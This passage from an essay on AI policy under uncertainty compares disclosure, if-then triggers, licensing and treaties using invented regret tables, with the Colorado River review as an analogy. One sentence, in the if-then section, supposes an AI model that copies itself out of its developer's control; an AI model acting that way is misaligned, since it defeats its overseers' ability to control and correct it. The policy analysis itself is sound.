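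Evaluators could also make triggers work better. In the invented example, suppose that triggers without evaluators would lead to a loss of 80 under a severe hazard with no time, and that early warnings from evaluators would cut this to 50. The largest regret for triggers would then be 45 without evaluators, which is higher than licensing's, and 15 with them, which is the lowest of the designs compared.

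Disclosure and incident reporting require the least from regulators, who have to define an incident and employ enough people to read the reports. They work well if the hazard is mild, or if it is severe but leaves time to respond. If a severe hazard leaves no time, the report comes after the disaster. In the 15 days that California allows for reporting most critical incidents, a network of hijacked computers that doubled in size every day would grow more than 32,000-fold. A regulator who receives no reports also cannot tell whether there were no incidents or they went unreported.

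If-then rules need the most exact knowledge. Officials have to decide which warning sign to watch and what level of it should trigger the safeguard, and estimate how long the safeguard takes to put in place. If they set the level too low, Mengesha warned, false alarms will damage the rule's credibility and bring pressure to relax it. If they set it too high, harm will build up unnoticed. The rules also fail when a danger matches none of the written conditions. Mengesha found no triggers in the companies' current policies for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or for psychological harm that develops slowly among vulnerable users.

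Competition can weaken if-then rules too. Mengesha noted that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. One careless company could then lead a careful one to loosen its rules. A law that applied to both would prevent this within one country.

Of the five designs, only a treaty could deal with a dangerous model built in another country. It does worst if the hazard is mild, since it would hold back useful models everywhere and could restrict the research that might show the hazard was mild. Governments would need to know where the world's advanced chips are, how much computation is dangerous, and whether other governments are cheating.

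Uncertainty also makes a treaty harder to agree on. Mengesha cited experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point was or how bad the catastrophe would be, their contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Governments differ from a few people in an experiment because they can negotiate for years and inspect each other. But if the result holds for governments, better measurements of AI danger might do more for a treaty than better drafting.

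Some of what a treaty needs would be useful even without a treaty. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on exercises built around a severe scenario involving AI and biology. They suggested that the US government needed ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, earlier warning of disease outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Outbreak warnings would be useful even if AI never caused an epidemic.

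Reporting, evaluators and early warning are worth starting under almost any forecast, since they cost little if the hazard is mild and provide information that the stricter designs depend on. A government that did only this would be relying on having time to respond after a warning.

### Invented costs

Anyone can invent costs that favour a policy they already like. One defence is to check how far a cost has to change before the ranking does. Licensing would tie with triggers only if its cost under a mild hazard fell from 40 to 15. Small steps would rank first only if their cost under a severe hazard with no time fell from 100 to below 45. A reader who finds both changes implausible can accept the ranking without believing the numbers, as long as the triggers work in time.

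The losses also have no common unit. A single figure would have to combine deaths from an accident, deaths from a drug's delay, lost income, and lost freedom to study a model. William Gorham's staff could not compare health with education for much the same reason. An analyst can instead make a separate table for each goal, but different policies may then come out best in different tables, and politicians still have to choose.

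A stranger weakness of Savage's rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose we add a treaty to the example, with costs of 90 under a mild hazard, 80 under a severe hazard with time, and 5 under a severe hazard with no time. The treaty's largest regret is 85, so it loses badly. But it lowers the best possible cost under a severe hazard with no time from 35 to 5, which raises the largest regret of triggers to 40. Licensing's largest regret stays at 35, so licensing now wins, even though the costs of both policies are unchanged. The rule is therefore useful for finding weak points but risky for settling a close decision.

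### Missing futures

The Californian water agency's planners left climate change out of their first plan, and better arithmetic could not have fixed that. The method can test only the futures that people choose to include.

The federal government's recent review of the Colorado River shows how much work it takes to choose carefully without probabilities. The river supplies about 40 million people, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, found no scientific consensus on how likely any future flow was, so it tested its options without assigning odds. The bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the 400 simulated flow records it used. Some draw on scientists' reconstruction of a drought between 1576 and 1600, before anyone measured the river. Staff also discarded 996 of the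 5,600 records in one set because they looked implausibly wet, which was sensible but still a judgement about which futures to count. Even after this testing, experts in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* thought some options did too little about scarcity and climate change.

AI planners have no gauge readings going back to 1906 and nothing like the sixteenth-century drought, but they can at least avoid relying on one forecast. Xavier wanted rules that would still be usable if AI progress slowed, continued at its present rate or accelerated, because scenarios to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, come without probabilities. Those three cases differ only in speed, so they leave out other kinds of surprise. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Kolt and colleagues criticised its definition of systemic risk, which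 covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harms, for largely ignoring the unpredictable ways failures spread between connected systems.

Adding a missing future does not always help, because regret measures the difference between policies, not the danger itself. Suppose a severe hazard escapes every test, so that licensing costs 90 and the other two policies cost 100 each. The largest regrets stay at 35, 65 and 10, and triggers still have the smallest, although every policy ends in disaster. The best response to this future is to look for a policy not yet in the table, which a government that looked only at regret would miss.

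### Politics after the analysis

The Colorado review also shows that good analysis does not always lead to agreement. Before it began, RAND had helped the states that share the river agree on which futures threatened them. The government then spent four years working with all seven states on new rules and published an online tool that let anyone design and test a plan. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the states still had not agreed on long-term rules.

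The U.S. government had intended to adopt Colorado River rules that would last about 20 years. Instead, on 21 August 2026, it adopted a ten-year framework under which it expects to issue new operating rules every two years, starting with a set for 2027 and 2028 (U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026)). The river's two main reservoirs had reached record lows in the preceding weeks. The framework is the kind of adaptive plan that analysts of robust decision-making recommend, but the government adopted it because the states could not agree on anything longer.

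The states had the same simulations, but Utah was "encouraged" by the plan while Arizona found it "draconian" (Cohen and Fernandez, 2026, *Utah is ‘encouraged’ while Arizona sees the feds’ Colorado River plan as ‘draconian’*). They reacted differently because the plan allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada, or 40% of their normal 7.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The states upstream, including Utah, would contribute at most 200,000 acre-feet a year, and only voluntarily.

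A table that gives a single cost for each AI policy hides the same kind of conflict. AI companies and their customers would bear most of the cost of licensing if the hazard were mild. Under small steps, the cost of 100 in a severe hazard with no time would fall mostly on people who had no say in how the model was built. A company could therefore rationally lobby for the policy with the largest regret for society as a whole. Listing the costs separately for AI companies, their users and everyone else would not end the argument, but legislators could at least see who would bear the cost of each kind of mistake.
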